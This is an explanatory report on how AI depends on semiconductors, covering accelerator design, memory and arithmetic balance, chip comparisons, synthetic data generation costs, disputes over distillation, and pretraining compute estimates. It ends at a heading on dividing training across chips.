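# How AI depends on semiconductors: chips in data generation, training and inference

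## What an AI chip does and which stages of AI need it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do the huge amount of simple arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for video games. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips do similar work. All of them are called semiconductors, after the materials they are made from, such as silicon, whose conductivity manufacturers can control. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, ranks AI chips as the most important physical input to training and deploying AI systems.

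In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University was already arguing that AI at scale was close to impossible without specialised, state-of-the-art chips. Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, estimated that AI-specific chips were 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as ordinary processors for training. That range is very wide, and the estimate predates ChatGPT by more than two years, but AI-specific chips are still the more cost-effective choice.

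### From raw data to a deployed model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and instructions for combining them with an input. Developers go through several stages to find useful values for the weights and then use them.

Data generation comes first. Developers collect text, images and other material, remove the bad parts, and add synthetic data produced by a model or simulator. Filtering can mean running a small model over billions of pages, and writing synthetic text means running a large one, so developers use AI chips before training starts.

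Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. The training program compares each prediction with the real text, works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

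Inference is running a trained model to produce output. A developer pretrains a model once, but inference happens every time somebody asks it a question.

The stages overlap more than this order suggests. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. Generating synthetic text is also inference. Once a model is deployed, developers can train its successor on text it wrote and on records of how people used it and where it failed. The chips a company buys to serve customers can therefore also produce training data.

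### Why the arithmetic suits a parallel chip

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and most of the work in a layer is multiplying the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights. To compute one output, the chip multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the products. Computing all 4,000 outputs takes 16 million multiplications and about as many additions. No output depends on any other, so 4,000 arithmetic units could compute them all at the same time.

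Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of identical layers. Each layer pairs an attention step, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, with a feed-forward network. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, attribute about two thirds of the parameters and operations to the feed-forward part. Both parts are mainly matrix multiplication, with some steps in between that take little computation.

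A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, is poorly suited to matrix multiplication. It has a modest number of powerful cores and uses much of its silicon to predict the next instruction and reorder work, so that one long, varied sequence of steps finishes quickly. Matrix multiplication has almost no decisions to predict, so a GPU instead uses its silicon for arithmetic units and issues the same instruction to many of them at once.

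Current GPUs also have more specialised circuits called tensor cores, which can do little except multiply small blocks of matrices and add up the results. They do this work much faster than the general arithmetic units on the same chip. For its H100 GPU, launched in 2022, NVIDIA (2022) gave a preliminary peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the tensor cores, compared with 120 trillion for the general units.

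The unit in these figures is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these a chip can do each second. Manufacturers quote the peak FLOP/s, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves.

### The parts of an accelerator

The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and it limits how fast the chip can calculate. In the H100, it measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors, 528 active tensor cores and 50 megabytes of shared on-chip memory. This memory is extremely fast, but there is little of it because it takes up area that could otherwise hold arithmetic units.

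The model is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the logic die in the same package. The H100 has five stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes and, according to NVIDIA, can be read at 3.35 terabytes per second. HBM's capacity limits how much of a model one chip can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, too much for a single H100. HBM's bandwidth limits how quickly data reaches the arithmetic units. According to Epoch AI, HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

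Memory sits close to the die because moving data farther takes more energy. Fetching a 64-bit number from memory outside the chip takes roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on it, according to figures that Patel and Singh reproduce. Those figures are for 45-nanometre chips, a generation well over a decade old, but Patel and Singh hold that the gap has not narrowed in proportion to the progress in logic.

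The third part is the interconnect, the links that carry data from chip to chip. Each H100 has 900 gigabytes per second of bandwidth over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard connection to the rest of the server. NVLink is about a quarter as fast as the H100's own HBM, and PCIe about one twenty-sixth. Every frontier model needs many chips, and the interconnect limits how well they can share one model. Speeding up one part does little when another is the bottleneck. *Co-Fabric*, a September 2026 paper on linking accelerators, traces the supply of data from storage through the server's ordinary memory to HBM and describes how the accelerator stalls when this chain cannot keep pace, however fast its own memory is.

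### Number formats

A computer stores a fractional value in a fixed number of bits, some for its size (the exponent) and others for its leading digits (the mantissa). Scientific computing generally uses 64 bits, and AI once used 32. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, because an output that sums thousands of products is not very sensitive to a small rounding error in each.

Halving the number of bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, because circuits that multiply shorter numbers need fewer transistors, so more circuits fit on the chip, and because the same memory and wiring deliver twice as many numbers per second. The H100's tensor cores peak at about 495 trillion operations per second in Nvidia's reduced 32-bit mode, 990 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

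Shorter number formats are less accurate. Eight bits allow only 256 different patterns, so the H100 supports two 8-bit formats, one with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits for precision, the other with five and two for range. It adds up the products in 16 or 32 bits so that rounding errors do not accumulate. Outliers still cause errors. According to Patel and Singh, in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters a few of the intermediate values are about a hundred times larger than the rest, and a naive conversion to 8-bit integers sharply degrades the model, so engineers have had to devise ways of treating those values separately. Common formats have now shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for them to shrink further. If that is right, smaller formats, one of the main sources of faster chips over the past decade, can add little more speed.

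Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the figure above. That speed requires sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips weights that developers have set to zero in a regular pattern. Without it, the speed is half as high, according to a footnote in the datasheet. Most comparisons, including those below, use the lower, "dense" figure.

### The balance between arithmetic and memory

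An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its HBM, a ratio of roughly 590 operations per byte. An 8-bit number takes up one byte, so the H100 reaches its full speed only if it uses each number it fetches in about 590 operations on average. With less reuse, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time while they wait for data from memory.

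Engineers express this as the roofline model. Let *P* be the chip's peak speed, *B* its memory bandwidth, and *I* the number of operations that a task performs per byte it reads. The highest speed the task can reach is then the smaller of two quantities:

speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

The two are equal when *I* = *P*/*B*, which is 590 for the H100. Memory limits the speed when *I* is lower than this, and arithmetic limits it when *I* is higher.

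*I* varies widely between tasks. Suppose the chip multiplies a large matrix of 8-bit weights by a single list of inputs. It reads each weight and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition, so *I* is 2. The speed is at most 3.35 × 10¹² × 2, or 6.7 trillion operations per second, about a third of one percent of the peak. If the chip instead multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices of 8-bit numbers, it reads 2*n*² bytes and performs about 2*n*³ operations, so *I* is about *n*. The H100 can in principle run at full speed when *n* is 590 or more. The chip must keep the numbers in its on-chip memory while it reuses them, but a 590-by-590 matrix takes only about 350 kilobytes of the 50 megabytes available. Software splits larger matrices into tiles that fit.

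Processing many inputs together makes the first case more like the second, because the chip loads each weight once and uses it for all of them. The H100 would reach its balance point at about 295 inputs at a time, if we ignore the traffic for the inputs themselves.

Training and reading a long prompt both multiply large matrices, which can keep the arithmetic units well supplied with data. Writing an answer token by token is more like multiplying a matrix by a list, and memory usually limits its speed. Patel and Singh cite H100 utilisation figures of 80 to 90% for a well-tuned matrix multiplication, but only about 35% for FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for the attention step. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) survey many kinds of accelerator in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* and also conclude that peak arithmetic speed is rarely the limit by itself.

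*AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that the peak computing speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold in 20 years, while memory bandwidth rose 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. The trend in recent Nvidia chips is less one-sided. At 8-bit precision, the A100 of 2020 could perform about 310 operations in the time it took to move one byte to or from memory, and the H100 could perform 590. The H200 kept the H100's computing speed but had faster memory, which lowered the ratio to about 410. In its successor, the B200, the ratio is about 560. Chip designers can partly narrow the gap by paying for more HBM.

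### GPUs, TPUs and other custom chips

Designers have chosen fairly similar balances, with a few deliberate exceptions. The specifications below come from Patel and Singh's review, except for the H100's peak figure, which comes from Nvidia. The B200's 8-bit speed is double its 16-bit speed, and the last two columns are calculated by division.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | H100-equivalents | Operations per byte at balance |
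|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (GPU) | 1,979 | 80 GB HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 1.0 | 590 |
| Nvidia B200 (GPU) | about 4,500 | 192 GB HBM | 8.0 TB/s | 2.3 | 560 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 192 GB HBM | 7.37 TB/s | 2.3 | 630 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 | 144 GB HBM | 4.9 TB/s | 1.3 | 510 |
| Groq LPU | 750 | 0.23 GB on-chip | 80 TB/s | 0.4 | 9 |

The GPU is the most flexible of these chips. It runs almost any parallel program, and researchers have years of software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. That software matters as much as the hardware. AMD's MI300X has a higher nominal speed than Nvidia's H100 (1,307 versus 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second), but in an independent benchmark that Patel and Singh cite, it reached only about 620 and was slower than the H100. They attribute this to AMD's less mature software.

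A TPU gives up some of that flexibility. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours, so that one read from memory serves a whole row or column. The design is very efficient on large, regular matrix multiplications. It is less efficient when the input length keeps changing, because the software must either pad short inputs with useless zeros or prepare separate versions of the program. Xu and colleagues describe this trade-off. Amazon's Trainium is also a custom chip for neural networks, and Amazon sells it more on price than on peak speed.

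The chip company Groq makes a processor with no HBM. It keeps all its data in on-chip memory, which has about 24 times the bandwidth of the H100's memory. Each chip holds so little that serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 of them, but together they generate around 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an H100. Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth about $20 billion. Google's eighth TPU generation reportedly comes in separate versions for training and inference. Nvidia's deal and Google's separate versions suggest that one design does not suit every stage of AI, and Patel and Singh conclude that no single design is best for all workloads.

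Because so many chip designs are in use, analysts usually add them up in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* computes it by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By late 2025, on Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by number and more than 66% of the computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

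H100-equivalents leave out memory and interconnect. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page for November 2026 has a new index that rates chips for inference on memory, interconnect and arithmetic. By that measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents would have missed much of that growth.

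### The other chips in the server

AI accelerators work alongside thousands of other chips. For their 2026 report *Powering AI*, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chipmakers, and the consultancy Deloitte counted over 4,500 packaged chips in a leading AI server rack, according to the association's announcement as carried by I-Connect007. These packages contain about 20,000 dies, since one package can hold many, according to EMSNow's summary of the report. Few of the packages are accelerators. WNIE's *AI Servers Are Reshaping the Entire Electronics Supply Chain* gives the current example of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs, with 576 HBM stacks inside their packages, and 36 CPUs. If the rack in the report is similar, GPUs and CPUs make up under 3% of its packaged chips.

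The CPUs run the operating system, prepare data and start work on the GPUs. Ordinary memory (DRAM) is slower than HBM but cheaper, and it holds data the accelerators will need soon. Flash storage keeps training data and saved copies of the model. In long conversations, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue without rereading everything can outgrow the accelerator's HBM, and operators then move them to DRAM and flash, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Switch chips connect the GPUs within a rack, and network chips and optical transceivers carry data between racks.

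Power chips make up another large group. An accelerator can draw around 1,000 watts, and its logic runs at roughly one volt, so the supply has to deliver about a thousand amperes at a very steady voltage. Converters lower the voltage in several stages, raising the current, while sensors and controllers monitor temperature and load. These cheap parts, which the industry calls foundational chips, make up most of the chips in the rack but only about 10% of the total chip value. The association has an interest in stressing them because it lobbies for makers of every kind of chip, but a rack cannot run without its power converters.

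## Data generation: collecting, filtering and synthesising training data

Data generation uses a wider mix of chips than any later stage. Sensors record images, sound and movement, flash and memory chips hold the files, CPUs collect and clean text, and accelerators run the models that grade the text and now also write a large share of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open language models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team trained four of them on the same 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which are synthetic. It published its data and the programs that produced it, which few developers do.

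### Recording and storing raw data

Much training text starts as typing on a phone or laptop, which takes hardly any computing. Digital cameras capture pictures with an image sensor, a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Light frees electric charge in each cell, and circuits on the chip measure the charge and convert it into a number. The microphones and motion sensors in a phone are also small chips, and many self-driving cars also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

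Video takes up far more space than text. One hour of uncompressed 4K video, at three bytes per pixel and 30 frames per second, fills about 2.7 terabytes. The K2 Team graded 6.75 trillion tokens of web text for quality, which at four or five bytes per token is about 30 terabytes, or 11 hours of such video. Compression circuits in cameras shrink video a hundredfold or more, but large video collections are still much bigger than any text corpus.

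Developers keep these files on flash chips or on hard disks, which store data magnetically and cost less per byte. Both are slow when a program has to jump around in the data, so programs copy the part they are working on into DRAM. For example, a model should be trained on documents in random order, but a corpus of trillions of tokens does not fit in one server's memory. The K2 Team's program reads through the stored files once and sends each document to a randomly chosen temporary file. It then loads each temporary file, which is small enough to fit in memory, shuffles it and writes it out again.

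The team also built a search engine over 994 million of its documents, which it cut into 4 billion passages. A small neural network turns each passage into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. At four bytes each, those numbers would fill about 12 terabytes, more DRAM than most servers have. Compressing them to 16 bytes per passage reduces the total to about 64 gigabytes. In place of text, the index holds each passage's position in the stored files, so the program reads only the passages it needs from storage.

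### Collecting and filtering text

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. Most AI developers start from public archives of crawled pages, such as Common Crawl, and then clean the pages by extracting the text from the page code, identifying the language, and removing menus, unwanted sites and personal information. CPUs do this work because it consists of many small decisions that differ from page to page.

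CPUs usually remove duplicates too. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document and looks for others with the same one. To catch near-copies, it fingerprints many short sequences of words in each document and checks how many fingerprints two documents share. When the K2 Team found the same text in two sources, it kept the copy from the source it ranked higher.

Judging whether a page is worth learning from is harder, and some of this work runs on accelerators. The K2 Team ran three classifiers, programs that score each page, over 7.75 billion web documents. Two are simple enough to run on a CPU. The third, FineWeb-Edu, is a small neural network that runs much faster on an accelerator. Its makers trained it on grades from 0 to 5 that a 70-billion-parameter language model had given to sample pages. Each document received the best of its three scores, and about 15% of the tokens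 were in the top tier. Running a classifier takes little compute because it reads each page once and produces a single score.

Some additions to training data need no accelerator. The K2 Team attached a few questions to each longer top-tier page, such as how often a given letter occurs in it, and computed the answers with an ordinary program.

### Writing text with a teacher model

Developers call a model that writes training text for another model a teacher. A large teacher can write textbooks, stories or solved problems from a short prompt, drawing mostly on what it learned in training. It can also rephrase an existing web page, for instance as a list of questions and answers, so that the facts come mainly from the page. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, described rephrasing as the dominant approach that year. NVIDIA promotes rephrasing partly as a way to recover pages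 that older filters would have discarded.

The K2 Team gave 250 million mathematics problems to two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the solutions and the reasoning behind them. GPT-OSS then rewrote the Qwen solutions as study guides and dialogues, which added another 2 trillion tokens.

Generating synthetic data is inference, so the teacher model needs the same accelerators and HBM as a model that answers customers, and a company short of chips has to choose between the two. Synthetic data is the more flexible job because no user is waiting for the result. The operator can process hundreds of documents together and run the work at night, when there are fewer customers. The teacher generates each document independently, so as long as it fits on one chip, the chips need no fast links between them. DatologyAI's software runs on clusters with several types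 of GPU. Older chips also work. For the Portuguese-language models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the developers generated their synthetic text over four months on 16 of Nvidia's A40 GPUs, a model from 2020.

### What a trillion tokens costs

Suppose a developer wants a trillion synthetic tokens, and the teacher model is small enough for one chip to generate 5,000 tokens per second. The job takes 10¹² / 5,000 = 200 million chip-seconds, or about 56,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $110,000, and a thousand chips finish it in 56 hours. With a large teacher that generates 100 tokens per second per chip, the job takes 2.8 million chip-hours and costs $5.6 million, and a thousand chips need almost four months. The price is also an assumption, but it is within the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu (2026) assumed for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority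 of R&D compute spending*.

The best-documented large project is FinePhrase, a dataset from the AI company Hugging Face. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team used SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and lists of frequently asked questions. This took 100 H100s about six days. The paper also lists the computing used for earlier datasets, including REWIRE, which was made with a 70-billion-parameter teacher model. For SYNTH, a corpus that the French company Pleias and its academic partners wrote from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles, the table gives the makers' own figure from *It's All Training* (2026).

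| Dataset | Teacher | Tokens written | Chip-hours | Tokens per second per chip | Chip-hours per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 (H100) | 9,200 | 30,000 |
| SYNTH | fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 6,145 (H100) | 3,600 | 77,000 |
| REWIRE | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | 352,000 (H100) | 320 | 880,000 |
| Tucano 2 | several models | 9.3 billion | 48,000 (A40) | 54 | 5.2 million |

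FinePhrase and REWIRE both ran on H100s, but FinePhrase generated 29 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, mostly because its teacher was smaller. REWIRE's teacher is too big for a single H100. Tucano 2, which ran on A40s, was slower still. The A40 has about a fifth of the H100's memory bandwidth, which explains only a small part of the gap with FinePhrase, so the choice of teachers and software must have mattered a great deal. At the rates for FinePhrase and REWIRE, the K2 Team's 10 trillion synthetic tokens would have taken between 300,000 and 9 million H100-hours. The true figure is probably well inside that range, because the team's teachers were larger than FinePhrase's SmolLM2 but included an efficient design that uses only part of its weights for each token.

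Most of these figures leave out work that never reached the dataset. Pleias and its partners used 6,145 H100-hours to generate the final version of SYNTH, but 16,044 in total. The K2 Team discarded mathematics solutions that exceeded a limit of 15,500 tokens, which wasted the chip time used to generate them. Questions about prime numbers made up 4% of its problems but accounted for 59% of the overlong solutions from one teacher model and 70% from the other.

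Checking synthetic data can cost more than generating it. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to write pairs of answers from which another model could learn what a helpful reply looks like. At Groq's prices for hosted models, writing them cost about $16. A 32-billion-parameter judge then compared the answers in each of 105,882 pairs, producing about 12,400 tokens per pair at a total cost of $1,053. The K2 Team avoids most of this expense by not checking its synthetic mathematics against known answers or running its synthetic code, on the theory that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of useful tokens. It does check one kind of text, replies to instructions such as "use exactly five paragraphs", because a few lines of ordinary code can do it.

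### What synthetic text can replace

Synthetic text is worth the chip time needed to generate it if a model learns more from it than from the pages it came from. Niklaus and colleagues tested this by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, half web text and half rephrased text, and averaging the scores on 12 benchmarks. A model trained only on the best web corpus scored 13.8, compared with 15.3 when pages were rewritten as mathematics problems and 14.8 when they were rewritten as tables. Using a larger model to rephrase the pages did not help. Rephrasing with Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model led to a score of 15.3, and with the 27-billion-parameter version to 14.8.

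Niklaus and colleagues think variety matters more than polish in synthetic training data. A small Qwen 3 model opened 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the same word. SmolLM2 often left its solutions unfinished, but it opened its texts in 1,897 different ways, and models trained on them learned more.

DatologyAI also found little benefit from teachers above 3 billion parameters. In its main result, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data to match what it achieved with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. This was a 7.7-fold speed-up, but RedPajama is an easy corpus to beat, and DatologyAI sells data curation. Against a strong synthetic dataset from Nvidia, the speed-up was 2.7-fold. The method has since been used for larger models. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic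 tokens for the American developer Arcee, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages.

Results like these mean a developer can use chip-hours on inference to save chip-hours in training. This trade becomes more favourable as models grow, because a bigger model takes longer to train on each token, while rewriting a page takes about the same chip time. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), producing the data took 27% of all H100-hours for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for one with 1.1 billion parameters.

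Epoch AI has projected that developers could run out of usable public text between 2026 and 2032, and an analysis by the marketing firm Graphite found that AI has produced more than half of new online content since January 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers both estimates and concludes that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can make up for a shortage of real data in pretraining. Mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. Purely synthetic training has worked for small models and for narrow tasks such as classifying text. The report finds that synthetic data does improve performance in the later phases of training.

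When Niklaus and colleagues trained a model only on synthetic tutorials, it scored 12.3, below the web baseline of 13.8, with most of the loss on common-sense questions. A model trained only on other models' text can also inherit their narrow range of phrasing and subjects. In the extreme case, which researchers call model collapse, quality decays over repeated rounds of such training.

SYNTH, a corpus drawn from about 58,700 articles, provides the main counterevidence. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH beat two models trained with the same amount of computation on human-written text, by 11 to 17 points. However, those two models learned from Wikipedia and educational PDFs rather than a broad web crawl, and the SYNTH models did poorly on tests of general web knowledge. When Niklaus and colleagues trained their own model on SYNTH, it scored 10.0, well below the web baseline.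 The two groups used different tests, but SYNTH probably draws on too few articles to cover what the web covers.

Nearly all these comparisons use small models, and the K2 Team found evidence that their results may not hold for larger ones. The team trained small models on several mixtures of web text and synthetic data, then used the trend to predict scores at full size. The mixture that was best at 1.5 billion parameters ranked worst of three at 32 billion. Mathematics and question-and-answer text helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more valuable as the models grew. The team therefore chose a web-heavy mixture, although it expected a difference of only about two points between the best and the worst. A corpus that is almost half synthetic can therefore still produce a strong model.

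### Simulators for robots and vehicles

The web has plenty of text but very few recordings of robot arms picking things up or of cars narrowly avoiding a crash, so developers generate this data with simulators. A simulator's physics program calculates how objects move and collide, and a GPU can run thousands of copies of a simulated robot at once. The rendering program draws what the robot's cameras would see. For realistic light and shadow, the renderer uses ray-tracing circuits, which Nvidia builds into its graphics cards but left out of the H100, so a company may need different GPUs for simulation and training.

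Developers of self-driving cars also replay recordings from real cars and change them, for instance by making another vehicle brake earlier. Some newer simulators are neural networks that generate video of what would happen next, so running them is also inference. Simulated physics is approximate, especially where objects touch, so a skill learned in simulation may fail on a real robot. To help skills carry over, developers randomly vary the friction, lighting and object weights in the simulation, and they still collect real data.

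### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is common and often uncontroversial. Companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the K2 Team's use of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, whose developers had released the weights, is also a form of distillation. With a closed model, a developer can only send questions and keep the answers. According to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), most leading providers of closed models, including Anthropic, do not allow others to distil them.

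A developer who distils a rival's model without permission benefits from the rival's chips. The rival uses chips to generate the answers, but the developer gains more from the training and failed experiments that made those answers good. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Assuming 2,000 tokens per answer, that is 26 billion tokens. Generating them at 100 tokens per second per chip would take about 72,000 chip-hours, or some $144,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Many companies could afford that, but few have the money to train the model that produced the answers.

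Anthropic said that MiniMax targeted Claude's coding and tool-use abilities. It attributed the campaign to MiniMax based on request metadata, the infrastructure behind the requests and timing that matched MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic made similar accusations against Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million exchanges) and DeepSeek (over 150,000), and said that the three companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders cannot check most of these claims because the evidence is in the logs of Anthropic, which competes with all three companies.

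CNN asked the three companies for comment, but Liu's report included no response from them. In The Hans India's *Anthropic Alleges Chinese AI Firms Copied Claude Data, Internet Pushes Back*, one critic points out that the Chinese companies had paid for their access, and Elon Musk calls Anthropic hypocritical because it had paid a settlement over its own training data. Both criticisms concern fairness and do not address Anthropic's factual claim.

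In June 2026, Anthropic made a larger accusation. It told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published its report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The report quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and distillation a standard technique. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not answer the charge about fake accounts.

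How much MiniMax gained is also unclear. Denain and Wu reason that a company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments of its own. MiniMax's spending fits that pattern, but that of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, does not. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale still requires advanced chips. This is true mainly of the later steps, when a developer trains on the answers or uses Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, because the exchanges themselves ran on chips that served Claude.

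## Pretraining: thousands of chips working as one machine

Once developers have a corpus, they pretrain the model on it. Unlike data generation, pretraining is a single job. All the chips work on the same set of weights and have to combine their results after each step before starting the next.

### One training step

Training on a batch of text, often millions of tokens, begins with the forward pass. The chips run the batch through the model's layers from first to last and compute a probability for every possible next token at every position. The program then compares these probabilities with the real tokens to compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. One pass over a text of 4,000 tokens yields about 4,000 predictions to learn from.

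The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. Each chip has usually processed only part of the batch, so the chips then exchange gradients over the interconnect and add them up.

Finally, a program called the optimiser updates the weights. It is usually a variant of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to calculate how far to move the weight.

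The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that one training step took about 20 seconds on 2,048 GPUs, including 0.29 seconds for the weight update. At that speed, the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens took some 235,000 steps.

### Counting the arithmetic

The amount of computing that pretraining needs follows from the size of the model and the amount of text:

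FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same size. One produces the gradients of the weights, and the other produces the gradients of the layer's input, which the previous layer needs to compute its own gradients. Each takes another 2 FLOP per weight, bringing the total to 6 FLOP per weight per token. The research group EleutherAI traces the formula to papers on scaling laws by OpenAI and DeepMind, which also checked it experimentally.

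The formula leaves out the part of the attention step that compares tokens with one another, which takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers who worked at Google DeepMind, gives the ratio of this extra arithmetic to the rest as *T*/(8*d*), where *T* is the length of the text in tokens and *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. With a *d* of 8,000, the extra arithmetic is about 6% of the rest for texts of 4,000 tokens, and equals the rest only at 64,000 tokens.

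Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction goes into the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, which gives 222 billion FLOP per token. DeepSeek's own count, which includes attention, is about 250 billion.

### A worked example

A model with 100 billion parameters that uses all of them for every token needs 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token in training, so pretraining it on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation it achieves about 3.5 × 10¹⁴, so the job takes 2.6 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 7.2 million chip-hours. That is more than 800 years on one chip or 30 days on 10,000 chips, and it costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour.

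DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of this method because its developer published the real figures. The same calculation, at the same 35%, gives 2.6 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, used a more detailed formula that includes attention, got about 2.5 million, and concluded that DeepSeek's design still followed the usual relation between model size and computing. The reported cost of $5.6 million is $2 per chip-hour.

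The example model also needs a lot of memory. In the lecture *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, Sam Foreman of Argonne National Laboratory (2026) uses the usual count of 4 bytes per parameter for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages. At 16 bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes, which is all the HBM of 20 H100s.

The chips also have to keep many of the forward pass's intermediate results for the backward pass. These can take up far more memory than the model. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, calculates both sizes for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a batch of 4 million tokens. The weights and optimiser state take 0.7 terabytes, and the saved results take almost 21 terabytes. Developers can reduce the memory needed by saving fewer results and recomputing the others, which requires extra arithmetic,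 or by processing the batch in smaller portions.

Even so, developers build large clusters for speed rather than memory. In the Llama 3 example, 225 TPUs with 96 gigabytes each could hold everything, but training would take almost five years, compared with 44 days on 8,960 TPUs. The 20 H100s that can just hold the 100-billion-parameter model would take 41 years to train it.

### Ways of splitting the work

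There are several ways to divide a training step among chips, and they differ mainly in what the chips have to send one another.

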